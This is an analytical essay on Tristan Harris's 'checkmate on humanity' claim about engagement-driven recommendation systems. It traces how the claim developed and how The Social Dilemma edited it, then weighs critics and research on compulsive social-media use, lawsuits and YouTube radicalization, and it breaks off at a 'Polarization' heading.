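# Tristan Harris's claim that technology overwhelming human weaknesses is "checkmate on humanity"

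## What did Harris say, and when?

Tristan Harris, an American technology ethicist, argues that people watching for the day when machines surpass human intelligence have missed an earlier and more decisive moment, when technology overpowers human weaknesses. He has called the outcome "checkmate on humanity", a phrase the Netflix film *The Social Dilemma* made famous in 2020.

Harris uses "weaknesses" to mean predictable limits of the mind that others can exploit, such as a short memory, a need for approval and quickness to outrage. He uses "strengths" to mean the intelligence and skills people bring to their work. A machine that cannot do someone's job may still be able to keep that person watching videos half the night, and Harris counts this as overwhelming a human weakness. He has called the point where technology overwhelms human weaknesses, which comes before it overtakes human strengths,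 the "inversion point".

### Harris and the attention economy

Harris traces the idea to his childhood, when he performed magic tricks and learned how little people notice the limits of their own attention. Harris (2017), in *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, gave Stanford students an example. If you ask half a room whether Africa has more or fewer than 50 countries, and the other half whether it has more or fewer than 150, the two halves will give different answers.

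Harris had studied at Stanford, graduating in 2006, and had joined the university's Persuasive Technology Lab, where the psychologist B.J. Fogg taught young engineers how software can change people's attitudes and behaviour. His project partner there, Mike Krieger, later co-founded Instagram. Persuasion here means any way of changing what someone believes or does, and manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits the person's judgement. Harris remembers a thought experiment from the last class of the semester, which was on the ethics of persuasive technology. In it, a designer has a perfect profile of one person's mind and can use it to persuade that person of anything.

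Harris also learned from experience at his own start-up, Apture, which made a tool that let news-site readers highlight something on the page and learn more about it. He recruited a team of 12 on the promise of helping people learn. But publishers such as The Economist, one of his customers, wanted readers to stay longer on their websites, and Apture's business depended on showing that they did.

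That is a small-scale version of the attention economy, the market in which companies compete for people's time and attention, mostly to sell advertising. These companies track engagement, which is how much people use a product, measured in clicks, watch time, shares and replies. Many also run recommendation systems, software that predicts which item a user is most likely to click, watch or share, and shows it next. Harris's most frequent examples are YouTube's suggested videos and Facebook's news feed. When he spoke of AI in these years, he mostly meant this kind of software, not chatbots.

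Google bought Apture in 2011. In *Tech Is 'Downgrading Humans'* (2019), a profile of Harris, Nicholas Thompson, then editor in chief of Wired, recounts that two years later Harris wrote an internal manifesto in which he asked the company to respect its users' attention. He sent it to ten friends, who passed it on. It spread through the company and reached Google co-founder Larry Page. An executive then let Harris work for about three years as a "design ethicist". Nusca (2018), in *It's Time for Tech Companies to Build More Humane Products*, describes the job as working out how to "ethically steer and manipulate the human mind". Harris left to campaign under the slogan "time well spent", and in February 2018 he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that presses companies and governments to change how products compete for attention.

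### The chess image, 2017 and 2018

Harris used the chess metaphor before he made the claim about weaknesses. He gave a talk at Stanford on 1 November 2017, while Congress was questioning Facebook, Google and Twitter about Russian use of their platforms in the previous year's election. He told the students that chess programs made odd moves at first, then good ones, until one beat Garry Kasparov, the strongest human player, and that such a program "doesn't unbeat" him. The same thing happened in the board game Go with Google's AlphaGo. He said technology companies had since directed such systems to "play chess against this human being's mind", meaning the user's. The winning move might be the next video, an outrageous news story or a political message. Harris argued that every click strengthened the system, because attention brought in money and money bought computing power. Stanford also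 released this passage as a separate clip, *The End Game of AI* (2017).

In the same talk, Harris discussed the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment from AI safety in which an AI told to make paper clips wrecks the world to make more of them. He said people were working to prevent such a runaway system, but "this basically already happened", under harmless-sounding names like "newsfeed".

By 2017 Harris was already saying that the machine had won permanently. He had not yet explained how a machine could win without being smarter than its opponent. Kasparov's defeat does not explain this, because he lost at what he did best, so if anything the machine overwhelmed a human strength.

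Harris used the word "checkmate" a year later, in a conversation with the historian Yuval Noah Harari that Thompson moderated. Thompson's edited text, *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, and WIRED's video, *How Humans Get Hacked* (2018), appeared on 4 October 2018. Harris described someone who opens one YouTube video after lunch and wakes "from a trance" three hours later. The viewer can see a few moves ahead, he said, but the computer has already played the game a billion times against other viewers. He then called Kasparov's loss to IBM's Deep Blue "checkmate against humanity for all time", because Kasparov was the best human player.

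Harris's remark compares YouTube to chess, and he qualified the comparison at once. He said people were not losing their agency completely, but the machine would win "a lot more often than not". Thompson still doubted the metaphor, because chess has a loser, whereas YouTube might recommend something worth watching. Harris replied that it depended on which game the system was playing. Software meant to help someone learn the ukulele could find the perfect lesson, but he said YouTube's software selected only what would keep the viewer on the screen.

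Neither the edited text nor the video transcript of this conversation contains the comparison of strengths and weaknesses, though people often trace Harris's whole claim to the conversation. It does contain parts of the idea. Harris says that magic tricks work on everybody, with or without a PhD, and that design should start from what people are vulnerable to. Harari imagines an AI helper that learns its owner's weaknesses in order to guard them. He also comes close to naming a threshold when he says that an algorithm does not have to understand people perfectly, only better than the average human being. But that threshold concerns knowledge, and neither man contrasts it with the later point when AI overtakes human intelligence.

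### Strengths and weaknesses, 2019

The comparison appears in Thompson's April 2019 profile. After founding the Center, Harris had largely dropped out of public view to look for better language. He wrote phrases on white paper hung around his office, and did the same in a room at a Big Sur retreat with his colleague Aza Raskin. In one of several "eureka moments" Thompson reports from these months, Harris realized that the danger comes when algorithms can sense people's emotional vulnerabilities and exploit them for profit, not when machines surpass human strengths, say by writing better symphonies than Beethoven. Thompson does not date this realization but places it before February 2019, when Harris and Raskin settled on "human downgrading" as a name for the combined harms of the race for attention.

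Thompson's part in both Wired pieces may explain the misattribution. He moderated the conversation that includes the word "checkmate", and about six months later he wrote the profile that includes the comparison. Readers could easily have confused the two, though this is conjecture.

Harris presented the new language on 23 April 2019 to about 300 people in a San Francisco jazz hall, including some employees of Apple, Google and Twitter. A short Axios report, *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019), has him saying that AI might not match humans at their best, but that machine learning had become very good at exploiting their weaknesses. "Exploiting" is clearer than the verbs Harris himself has used over the years, which include "overwhelms", "hacks" and "undermines".

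Near the start of *Humane*, the full transcript, Harris says everyone is watching for technology to overwhelm human strengths, replace people's jobs and reach the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines become smarter than humans. "But there's this much earlier moment," he says, "when technology actually overwhelms human weaknesses." He claims that crossing this point is at the root of bots, addiction, information overload, polarization, radicalization and the rest of human downgrading.

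"Checkmate" comes about two thousand words later. In between, Harris describes the features that he thinks turn phones into slot machines and cites figures on depression among girls. He then describes how YouTube builds what he calls a "voodoo doll" of each user from past clicks and tests videos on it to see which will hold the person longest. He gives several examples in which, he says, YouTube and Facebook steered people towards conspiracy theories. Next, he warns that the situation is "about to get even more dangerous". He says that software can infer personality from mouse movements and that AI can generate faces of people who do not exist, including faces that a particular viewer would find trustworthy. In the future, he says, those faces will speak whatever words that viewer trusts most.

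He then says that technology has to overwhelm only people's weaknesses, not their strengths: "This is overpowering human nature. And this is checkmate on humanity." In his next sentence, he returns to the comparison, saying that while people watched for technology to surpass their strengths, it had been manipulating their weaknesses, which are all that matter about a person to a magician.

Two months later Harris used the word "checkmate" twice more, in two different senses. At a hearing on persuasive technology on 25 June 2019 (date and title from Bye, *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris*), he gave the Senate Commerce Committee a short opening statement and a longer written one. In the opening statement he repeated that the public had "missed this earlier point when technology hacks human weaknesses", and added that hacking them is all it takes to gain control. His example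 was a magician, who does not need to know more astrophysics than an astrophysicist in the audience. He said companies first won attention with slot-machine rewards and endless scrolling, next with counts of followers and likes, and then with algorithms. The imbalance, he said, would keep growing until the arrival of deepfakes, which are synthetic images, voices or videos realistic enough to pass as genuine. He called deepfakes "checkmate on the limits of the human mind" and on the basis of trust.

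In the longer statement, Harris instead used "checkmate" for the combination of two ways to take control of human behaviour. One is to build AI that predicts more accurately what will manipulate a person. The other is to simplify people, so that they become more predictable and react to cruder stimuli. He argued that technology was doing both, and wrote, "This is checkmate humanity." He also changed Kasparov's role in the analogy. In 2017 and 2018 Kasparov stood for the beaten human, but here he is the opponent no ordinary player can hope to beat, and the YouTube viewer is playing against him.

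These claims describe different losses. People who cannot tell a real face from a fake one have lost a way of judging whom to trust, and that loss depended on a technology that was only arriving in 2019. Becoming predictable is a loss even if everything people see is genuine, and if Harris was right, it was already happening.

### The film's edit, 2020

*The Social Dilemma*, directed by Jeff Orlowski, was released on Netflix on 9 September 2020, according to the Center for Humane Technology's page on *The Social Dilemma* (2020). The Stanford Daily's *Netflix+Social Good?* (2020) reports that the film reached 38 million households in 28 days. Far more people encountered Harris's claim in the film than in any transcript.

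The filmmakers used footage of the April 2019 presentation and joined two passages that were separate on stage. In the film, Harris speaks of the "much earlier moment", lists the harms that follow from it and then says "checkmate on humanity". The list, which a review in Nautilus quotes as "addiction, polarization, radicalization, outrageification, and vanityification", leaves out the bots and information overload he included on stage. The film also cuts the AI-generated faces that had led up to the line. The reviewer, the neuroscience student Scott Koenig, took Harris to mean that social media itself was checkmate, and thought it an open question whether that was true.

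Harris continued to make the comparison without the chess metaphor. On the writer Sam Harris's podcast, Tristan Harris said that people waiting for AI to overwhelm human strengths had missed a "much much earlier point" at which technology undermined human weaknesses. Next Nature's *Is social media ruining the world?* quotes the passage.

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz then asked Harris about the edit, and whether "checkmate on humanity" put social media in its proper context, in an interview published in October 2020 as *'Social Dilemma' Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film*. Harris answered that the line had followed a different part of the presentation, about deepfakes and the cues people use to decide what to trust: a manner of speaking, a university sweatshirt, a follower count. By "checkmate" he had meant that once machines can fake all of these, nobody can be sure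 whether a person or a machine made what they are looking at. Kantrowitz objected that deepfakes were "a totally different technology" from the algorithms in the film.

Harris conceded that the film might have been clearer, but he defended the edit as an extension of his point. He said technology first overwhelmed a human weakness when it overloaded short-term memory, which people felt as having too many open tabs. He placed polarization and filter bubbles further along the same line, and said anyone who kept following it would "arrive at checkmate".

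His account matches the 2019 transcript on the order of events but leaves out part of the meaning. The line comes straight after the generated faces, but the sentences before and after it are about human weaknesses and restate the comparison Harris began with. The filmmakers therefore joined two statements of one idea. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics Program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, was harsher. In *'The Social Dilemma' Is a Half-Missed Opportunity*, she quotes Harris's remark about deepfakes, but not the defence that followed it, and calls the use of the line "simply misleading".

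She has a point about timing. In the interview, as in his opening statement to the Senate, Harris put the earlier threshold at the beginning of a process and checkmate at its end. The film merges the two, so checkmate seems to come as soon as technology overwhelms the first weaknesses. Harris himself had not kept them carefully separate. In his written statement to the Senate, more than a year before the film reached Netflix, he declared checkmate over systems that Google and Facebook were already running.

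## Does the argument hold?

Harris makes his case in talks and interviews, where the steps come in varying order and some go unspoken. Written out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Controlling people does not require outthinking them. It is enough to know their weaknesses.
2. Human minds share many weaknesses, and these are predictable.
3. Software that companies reward for engagement will find those weaknesses by trial and error, without understanding them.
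4. Such software reaches billions of people.
5. So people can lose control to technology before AI surpasses human intelligence.

The premises mostly concern influence, but the conclusion is about control, and much of the disagreement over Harris's claim is about whether one leads to the other. In 2018, Harari moved quickly from prediction to control. He defined hacking a human being as understanding someone well enough to predict what they will do, and told Thompson that whoever can do this "can usually also manipulate and control". His argument depends heavily on how often prediction does make control possible.

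### The magician, the chess program and the voodoo doll

Harris supports his premises mainly by analogy. He uses a magician to show that control does not require superior intelligence. In his written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, he described a spectator who hears "pick any card" and feels free, although the magician has already influenced the outcome. The same tricks work on physicists and children, which also suggests that people have weaknesses in common.

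Knowing about a weakness does not remove it. In 2018 Harris gave the example of someone in a virtual-reality headset who seems to be standing at the edge of a cliff and will resist a push despite knowing that the room has a floor. He added that flattery feels good even when the flatterer admits to making it up. These examples are fair, but a card trick lasts a minute and the spectator has no stake in which card comes up, so its success does not show that similar methods could change someone's vote or govern their habits for years.

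The chess analogy supports the claim that software can win without understanding. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess but do almost nothing else, so winning did not require general intelligence. The analogy does not support the claim about human weaknesses, and it assumes that a viewer and a recommendation system are opponents.

The "voodoo doll" that Harris says YouTube keeps of each user is an ordinary statistical model, and it shows how software might find weaknesses by trial and error. The software records what kept earlier viewers watching, finds those whose histories resemble this user's, and ranks candidate videos accordingly. The user's response then improves the next prediction. If insecure teenagers stay longer for certain dieting videos, those videos rise in the ranking, even if the software has no representation of vanity or fear and nobody at the company knows why the teenagers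 keep watching.

But a system can predict behavior well without controlling it. In the same Senate statement, Harris noted that recommendations drive 70 percent of YouTube's traffic and that people watch more than a billion hours a day. He concluded that algorithms "have already taken control of two billion people's thoughts". The 70 percent figure measures how viewers reached videos, so it doesn't show what they would have watched otherwise, let alone what they came to think.

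### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much a system can achieve with no general intelligence at all. Suppose that after each video a viewer goes on to another with probability p, and that p stays the same throughout the session. The chance of at least one further video is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. The expected number of further videos is therefore

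p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p).

If p is 0.3, the viewer watches about 0.43 further videos on average. If better selection raises p to 0.7, the average rises to 2.33, more than five times as many.

Raising p increases the number of very long sessions far more than it increases the average length. The viewer Harris described in 2018 lost three hours, which at ten minutes a video means 17 more videos after the first. The chance of getting that far is about one in 770 million when p is 0.3 and about one in 430 when p is 0.7. Harris told the Senate that YouTube had 1.9 billion users. If each of them had one session, two or three people would stay for three hours with p at 0.3, and about 4.4 million would with p at 0.7. Scale matters to the argument because a modest influence on the typical viewer can still produce millions of extreme cases.

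But the typical viewer has not lost control. Even with p at 0.7, just over half of viewers stop after one further video or none, and everyone stops eventually. People can also bring p back down. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes, so switching it off may make stopping easier. If that lowered p from 0.7 to 0.5, the average number of further videos would fall from 2.33 to 1.

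The formula also doesn't explain why p rose. Excellent ukulele lessons would raise it as surely as conspiracy videos would. A high p is evidence that software has exploited a weakness only if the viewer would, in some sense, rather have stopped.

### Is it checkmate?

Checkmate implies a winner, a loser and a final position. Thompson had already questioned whether YouTube's viewers must be losers, and it is just as doubtful that the position is final. A checkmated player has no legal moves left, but in Harris's own account people can still respond in several ways.

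In the 2019 presentation in which he declared checkmate, Harris also said that YouTube had fixed its flat-earth, anorexia and anti-vaccine recommendations, at least in English. He thought only about a thousand people needed to change what they were doing. He ended by saying that once people become aware of how technology hijacks human nature, "we have choice". That is hard to reconcile with the examples of the cliff and the flattery, where awareness did not help much. He made a more modest claim to Kantrowitz in 2020, saying that someone who sees that 3,000 people like a post, and stops to ask whether it is true, gains "one micro degree of free will".

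The Center for Humane Technology's *Technology is Downgrading Humanity*, a summary of the 2019 agenda, separates the two claims more clearly than Harris usually does. It describes the point at which technology surpasses human weaknesses as having "already happened", but says checkmate will follow "unless we change course right now". In chess, that position would be check, because the player must respond to the attack and still can.

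It is unclear when technology would cross the earlier threshold. Harris models it on the singularity, a single moment that divides before from after, but the weaknesses he described to Kantrowitz lie on a continuum that starts with short-term memory. If overloading memory is enough, technology crossed the threshold when people first had too many browser tabs open, which was not a catastrophe. If technology has to overwhelm most weaknesses first, Harris needs to show that it has done so. People also differ in how vulnerable they are. Thompson remarked that Harari, who meditates for two hours a day and uses no smartphone, was less hackable than Thompson himself.

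A continuum can still contain a point of no return, but someone has to say where it lies. Harris suggests the arrival of convincing deepfakes. He also told Kantrowitz that responsibility follows power, and spoke of a designer with "more than 50% influence over your actions". That sounds like a threshold, but he did not explain how anyone would measure it. Without a single threshold, the argument loses its parallel with the singularity and much of its drama, but it can still stand, because it concludes only that people can lose control before machines become smarter than they are.

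### Were there not always advertisers?

Advertisers, casinos and propagandists exploited human weaknesses long before recommendation systems existed. Harris's favourite comparison for a phone is a slot machine, which needs no AI. If overwhelming a weakness is enough for "checkmate on humanity", casinos had already achieved it.

Harris responded to a version of this objection at Stanford in 2017. He noted that people had always worried about radio, television and video games, but gave two reasons why this time was different. The first was that software now predicted which of millions of items was most likely to hold a particular person's attention. The second was social pressure. Television viewers never got messages saying they owed a hundred people a reply, and they could not watch an endless supply of friends having fun without them.

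Prediction does separate a feed from a billboard, which shows every passer-by the same thing. Social pressure is another difference, but it does not depend on AI. Kantrowitz pressed Harris on this, pointing out that conspiracy theories spread on WhatsApp even though it had no advertisements and no algorithm choosing what people saw. Harris replied that WhatsApp's parent company, Facebook, still depended on engagement, and that read receipts made people feel guilty about not answering. That may be true, but then ordinary design features and users forwarding messages to one another produce the effects that the argument attributes to learning software. Kantrowitz suspected that share and retweet buttons did more harm than algorithms. Harris answered that the algorithms would not work without those buttons.

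The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about technology in general than as a claim about AI. Harris himself normally says that "technology" overwhelms human weaknesses.

### An AI that guards its user

If software can find people's weaknesses, it might also protect them. Harari proposed this in the 2018 conversation, calling it "an antivirus for the brain". An AI would monitor its owner all day, learn the owner's weaknesses and block attempts to exploit them. If someone couldn't stop clicking on funny cat videos, the AI would block the next one and show a warning that somebody had just tried to hack them. It would also watch for political bias, such as the tendency of someone who dislikes Donald Trump to believe any story against him, however far-fetched.

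Thompson asked how the AI would tell a weakness from something its owner genuinely liked. Harris said this called for a richer philosophical framework. As a start, he would have an 80-year-old child psychologist think about what a 13-year-old watching dieting videos needs, instead of leaving it to a 22-year-old engineer. Earlier he had hinted at another test by imagining a YouTube that sent Thompson to meditate for two hours and then asked what he really wanted. By that test, a weakness is whatever leads people to do things they would reject on reflection. The test works for the cat videos, because Harari's viewer already knows they are a waste of time, but it works less well for political bias, since a partisan may reflect for two hours and still want the story.

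Harris agreed with the idea of a guardian but did not want it to be an optional product that only the rich could afford. He wanted the protection "baked into" technology for everyone, along with a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation that requires lawyers and doctors to act in their clients' interests. The following year, he asked the Senate to apply such a duty to technology companies.

That improves on Harari's version. An AI that knows all its owner's weaknesses has the power Harris fears, and Harari only stipulated that it would be neutral and serve nobody else. A legal duty at least gives the owner some recourse if the AI serves someone else. But a court would have to decide what the owner's interests are, which raises Thompson's question again.

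### Do the critics believe the advertising?

Some opponents think Harris has too low an opinion of people. Newton's 2019 Verge column, *The leader of the Time Well Spent movement has a new crusade*, quotes an anonymous executive at a large platform who had told Thompson, "Tristan sees humans as pawns incapable of managing their own lives." The executive imagined Harris reviewing a restaurant and accusing the cooks of adding flavour so that customers would come back.

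Harris can answer that he is calling people susceptible, not incapable, and that he includes himself. He told Kantrowitz that years of studying these techniques had not made him immune to likes and angry comments. A restaurant also does not test millions of dishes on a model of each diner. Still, the executive's remark about pawns has some basis, because in the 2019 presentation Harris asked whether humans were choosing all of this and answered "No."

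Newton doubted that so many social ills could have one cause, and called the idea "a reach". His column also slightly misstates the argument, saying Harris warned of technology that can simulate "not just the strengths of people but their weaknesses". The transcript reads "not the strengths of these people, but just their weaknesses", which is much easier for a machine and is the point of Harris's claim.

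Another criticism is that warnings like Harris's repeat the industry's own boasts. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology but presents the promised benefits as dangers. Motherboard, Vice's technology section, has since applied the word to warnings that AI will kill everyone. Harris is open to this criticism because the 70 percent figure came from YouTube's chief product officer, and Harris told Kantrowitz that he thought the company had since "stopped wanting to brag" about its recommendations. But a company's boast can be true, so the criticism is a good reason to look for independent evidence, not proof that Harris is wrong.

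The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow argues the point in more detail in *How to destroy surveillance capitalism*, a short book from 2020. He criticises Shoshana Zuboff, a business professor who holds that companies combine personal data with machine learning to modify behaviour. In a thread reprinted by Boing Boing (2020), Doctorow wrote that he shared her alarm about the companies but not her explanation of their power. He says critics rightly assume that most of what Big Tech says about itself is a lie, but make an exception for its sales pitches to advertisers, and so credit the companies with a "mind-control ray" from a 1950s comic book. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, reports that Doctorow later used the same phrase about what Mark Zuckerberg offers investors.

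Doctorow thinks the companies' methods are more ordinary. They find people who are already receptive, as nappy sellers do when they advertise near maternity wards. They help fraudsters reach people who do not know any better. They also dominate markets, so Google, which handles more than 86 percent of web searches, can mislead many people just by ranking a wrong answer first.

In *Cory Doctorow on the True Dangers of Surveillance Capitalism*, Owen grouped Harris with Zuboff by playing a January 2018 clip in which Harris speaks of a "civilization-scale mind control machine". Doctorow replied to such claims with the example of refrigerator advertising. Most people buy one refrigerator at most in a lifetime, so targeting people who have just bought a house might raise the success rate from a millionth of a percent to a hundred-thousandth, a tenfold improvement that still leaves almost everybody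 buying nothing.

Owen answered that targeting can do damage without being all-powerful. This is also the best defence of Harris, provided he drops the claim that technology controls minds. Selling someone a refrigerator is much harder than getting them to watch one more free video, so weak advertising does not show that feeds are weak at holding attention. Doctorow, one of the sharpest critics of Harris's argument, comes close to granting this. He told Owen that Facebook counts interactions and does more of whatever produced them, which "probably works reasonably often". This is the same trial and error that Harris describes. Doctorow also concedes in his book that computer networks locate vulnerable people and guide them towards more extreme ideas, though he thinks trauma and corrupt institutions made those people vulnerable.

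The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, saw no need to choose between surveillance and monopoly: "I think it's both." Harris has partly agreed, telling Kantrowitz that children who want to leave Instagram have nowhere to go but TikTok. The choice matters more for remedies. Doctorow wants governments to break up the companies, and fears that making the companies police their users' speech would only entrench them. He admitted to Owen that if Zuboff is right about the weapon, breaking them up would put it in more hands.

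## Did social media feeds overpower their users?

Harris told his San Francisco audience in 2019 that technology had already crossed the earlier threshold, overwhelming human weaknesses, and that this was at the root of addiction, radicalization and polarization. If he was right, social media feeds should change people's behavior in ways they would not choose. Researchers have since tested all three harms and found much clearer effects on people's time than on their politics.

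### Harris's YouTube figures

The 70 percent figure for YouTube's recommendations comes from Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, who gave it as a share of watch time at a trade show in January 2018. Harris has cited it loosely. In his written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, he supported it with a remark by Mohan about "what our recommendation engines are putting in front of you". Two months earlier, he had used the same remark to explain a different number, the 60 minutes a day that people spent watching on mobile phones. The 70 percent figure is probably sound as the company's own count, but YouTube also recommends channels that people already subscribe to, so some of this viewing would have happened anyway.

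Harris gave no source in either place for his claim that YouTube had recommended videos by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones 15 billion times. The figure appears to come from Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer whose website AlgoTransparency tracked the videos YouTube suggested. It must be an estimate, because outsiders cannot see what YouTube shows each user, and it counts suggestions displayed, not videos watched. It comes to about eight suggestions for each of the 1.9 billion users Harris mentioned to the Senate, over a period he did not state. He also said it exceeded the combined traffic of several large news organizations, but that compares thumbnails, which a viewer may never notice, with visits readers chose to make. YouTube had removed Jones's channel in August 2018, eight months before the presentation.

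In his third example, Harris said that about a year earlier YouTube had recommended anorexia videos to teenage girls who watched a dieting video, because those held their attention better. He gave no figure for how often this happened and did not say who had tested it. In the same talk he said that YouTube had since fixed the problem in English, but the fix may not have lasted. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up a test account for a fictional 13-year-old American girl, played a video about eating disorders on it, and judged about a third of YouTube's next recommendations to be harmful eating-disorder content. That test began with a more extreme video than the one in Harris's example.

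YouTube's own account of changing its recommendations supports Harris better than any of these figures. In January 2019 the company said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules or misinformed people in harmful ways. That December it reported that Americans were spending 70 percent less time, on average, watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers did not subscribe to. A change in ranking could not have removed so much viewing unless ranking had been producing it. But the change also counts against "checkmate", because the company reversed most of the effect within a year.

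### Compulsive use

Economists have come close to running the test Harris hinted at in 2018, by checking whether people use their phones more than they would choose to on reflection. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using an app today increases demand for it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use an app more today than they would have chosen in advance.

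In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed software that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. This group still spent 19 fewer minutes a day on the apps than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 fewer in the three weeks after that.

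To measure self-control, the researchers gave some participants, also chosen at random, a tool for setting a daily limit on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases users could not immediately override a limit once they reached it. Although nobody paid them to, 78 percent set limits that constrained them and kept using them through the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool. People who were using their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set such limits or give up money for the tool.

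The best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, comes from a model the researchers fitted to these data. They took the 22 minutes as a conservative estimate of the immediate effect of self-control problems. But extra use today also strengthens the habit, which raises use tomorrow. With that effect included, the model predicts that people without self-control problems would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, 31 percent below their starting level. Habit accounts for more than half of the predicted reduction. The estimate depends on assumptions about demand and how fast habits fade, although most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried implied a larger effect.

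Self-control problems affected some people far more than others. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that they added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Paying people to cut back raised their overall well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, depression or anxiety. The brief estimates that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, but cites estimates that a single platform gives its users benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Most people who overuse these apps still seem to get more from them than they lose.

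This supports Harris's claim that technology exploits a weakness, and suggests that about two-thirds of use has another explanation. The figure covers more than recommendation systems, because people can also spend longer than they intended browsing the web or messaging friends. It may be out of date, because the experiment predates the boom in short videos, which Allcott and colleagues think may be among the most engaging features of social media. The participants were adults with an average age of 34.

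### The Los Angeles verdict

Most of the recent lawsuits concern children. A 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM or Kaley brought the first to reach a jury. She said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and her lawyers argued that endless feeds, autoplay and notifications had hooked her and worsened her mental health. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction*, report that on 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta, negligent. It awarded $3 million in damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent and YouTube for 30 percent. Jurors recommended another $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Ten of the 12 agreed, one more than the law required.

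The trial judge refused to order a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers with depression and eating disorders, ended without a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that TikTok and YouTube settled before the trial started and that Meta settled with the second teenager during jury selection. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026). Thousands of similar suits are pending.

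The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harm to one person, not whether social media was the only or main cause. Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had spent about one minute a day on its short videos. The jury weighed this against her testimony and the companies' internal conduct, which an experiment on volunteers cannot examine. An experiment can measure an average effect because it assigns people to groups at random, but no one could run one on Kaley's childhood. The verdict about her does not estimate the effect on anyone else.

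The verdict also provides little evidence about recommendation systems. US law shields companies from liability for what their users post, so the court told jurors to ignore the content Kaley had seen. Jurors instead judged design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which can work without predicting what a particular child will find irresistible. The verdict is therefore more relevant to Harris's slot machine comparison than to his voodoo doll comparison.

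Meta's settlements with nearly every US state, worth up to $18 billion, require changes to the feed itself. For users under 18, the main terms include a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can lift, an end to visible like counts, and the option of a non-personalized feed, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). A federal judge has approved the main settlement, according to China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026). These terms closely match several of Harris's complaints, but they are not evidence that each feature does harm, because a company can settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

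### Radicalization

Harris's strongest evidence on radicalization is a leaked Facebook document that he described to Kantrowitz. According to the document, which The Wall Street Journal reported, 64 percent of the times people joined extremist groups were due to Facebook's own recommendations. This shows that the system helped people find such groups, but not how many of them already held extreme views or would have found a group by searching. Harris also told the Senate that more than half of the fascist activists in a study by the investigative group Bellingcat credited the internet with converting them. Because the study sampled activists, it cannot show how often people see the same material and are not persuaded.

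*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys with browsing records from 1,181 Americans in 2020. About 6 percent had watched a video from an extremist channel, and fewer than one percent of participants accounted for most of the time spent on such channels. These viewers had tended to score high on racial resentment and hostility to women in surveys two years earlier. Many subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other websites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for extremist videos and rarely followed them.

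*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian, Rivera-Lanas and colleagues, 2024) used automated accounts to test whether the recommender makes committed viewers more partisan. Each bot first watched the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube would treat it as that person. Some bots then kept copying the user's choices, while others only followed recommendations. The difference between what the two groups watched is the part of the user's viewing that the recommender does not explain. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users did, and the gap was widest for the heaviest partisan viewers. When a partisan bot switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

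Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or deliberately slanted recommendations (*Short exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). The slanted recommendations had little effect on their policy views. However, the sessions were short, and Harris's argument is about years of exposure.

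All of this work came after YouTube's 2019 changes, which Chen and colleagues say may explain their result. Harris could therefore have been right about the YouTube of 2016 or 2017. But the later evidence does not support his general claim that a system rewarded for watch time will "always" tilt people towards what he calls "crazytown", because YouTube's system did not do this to most viewers in 2020.

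### Polarization

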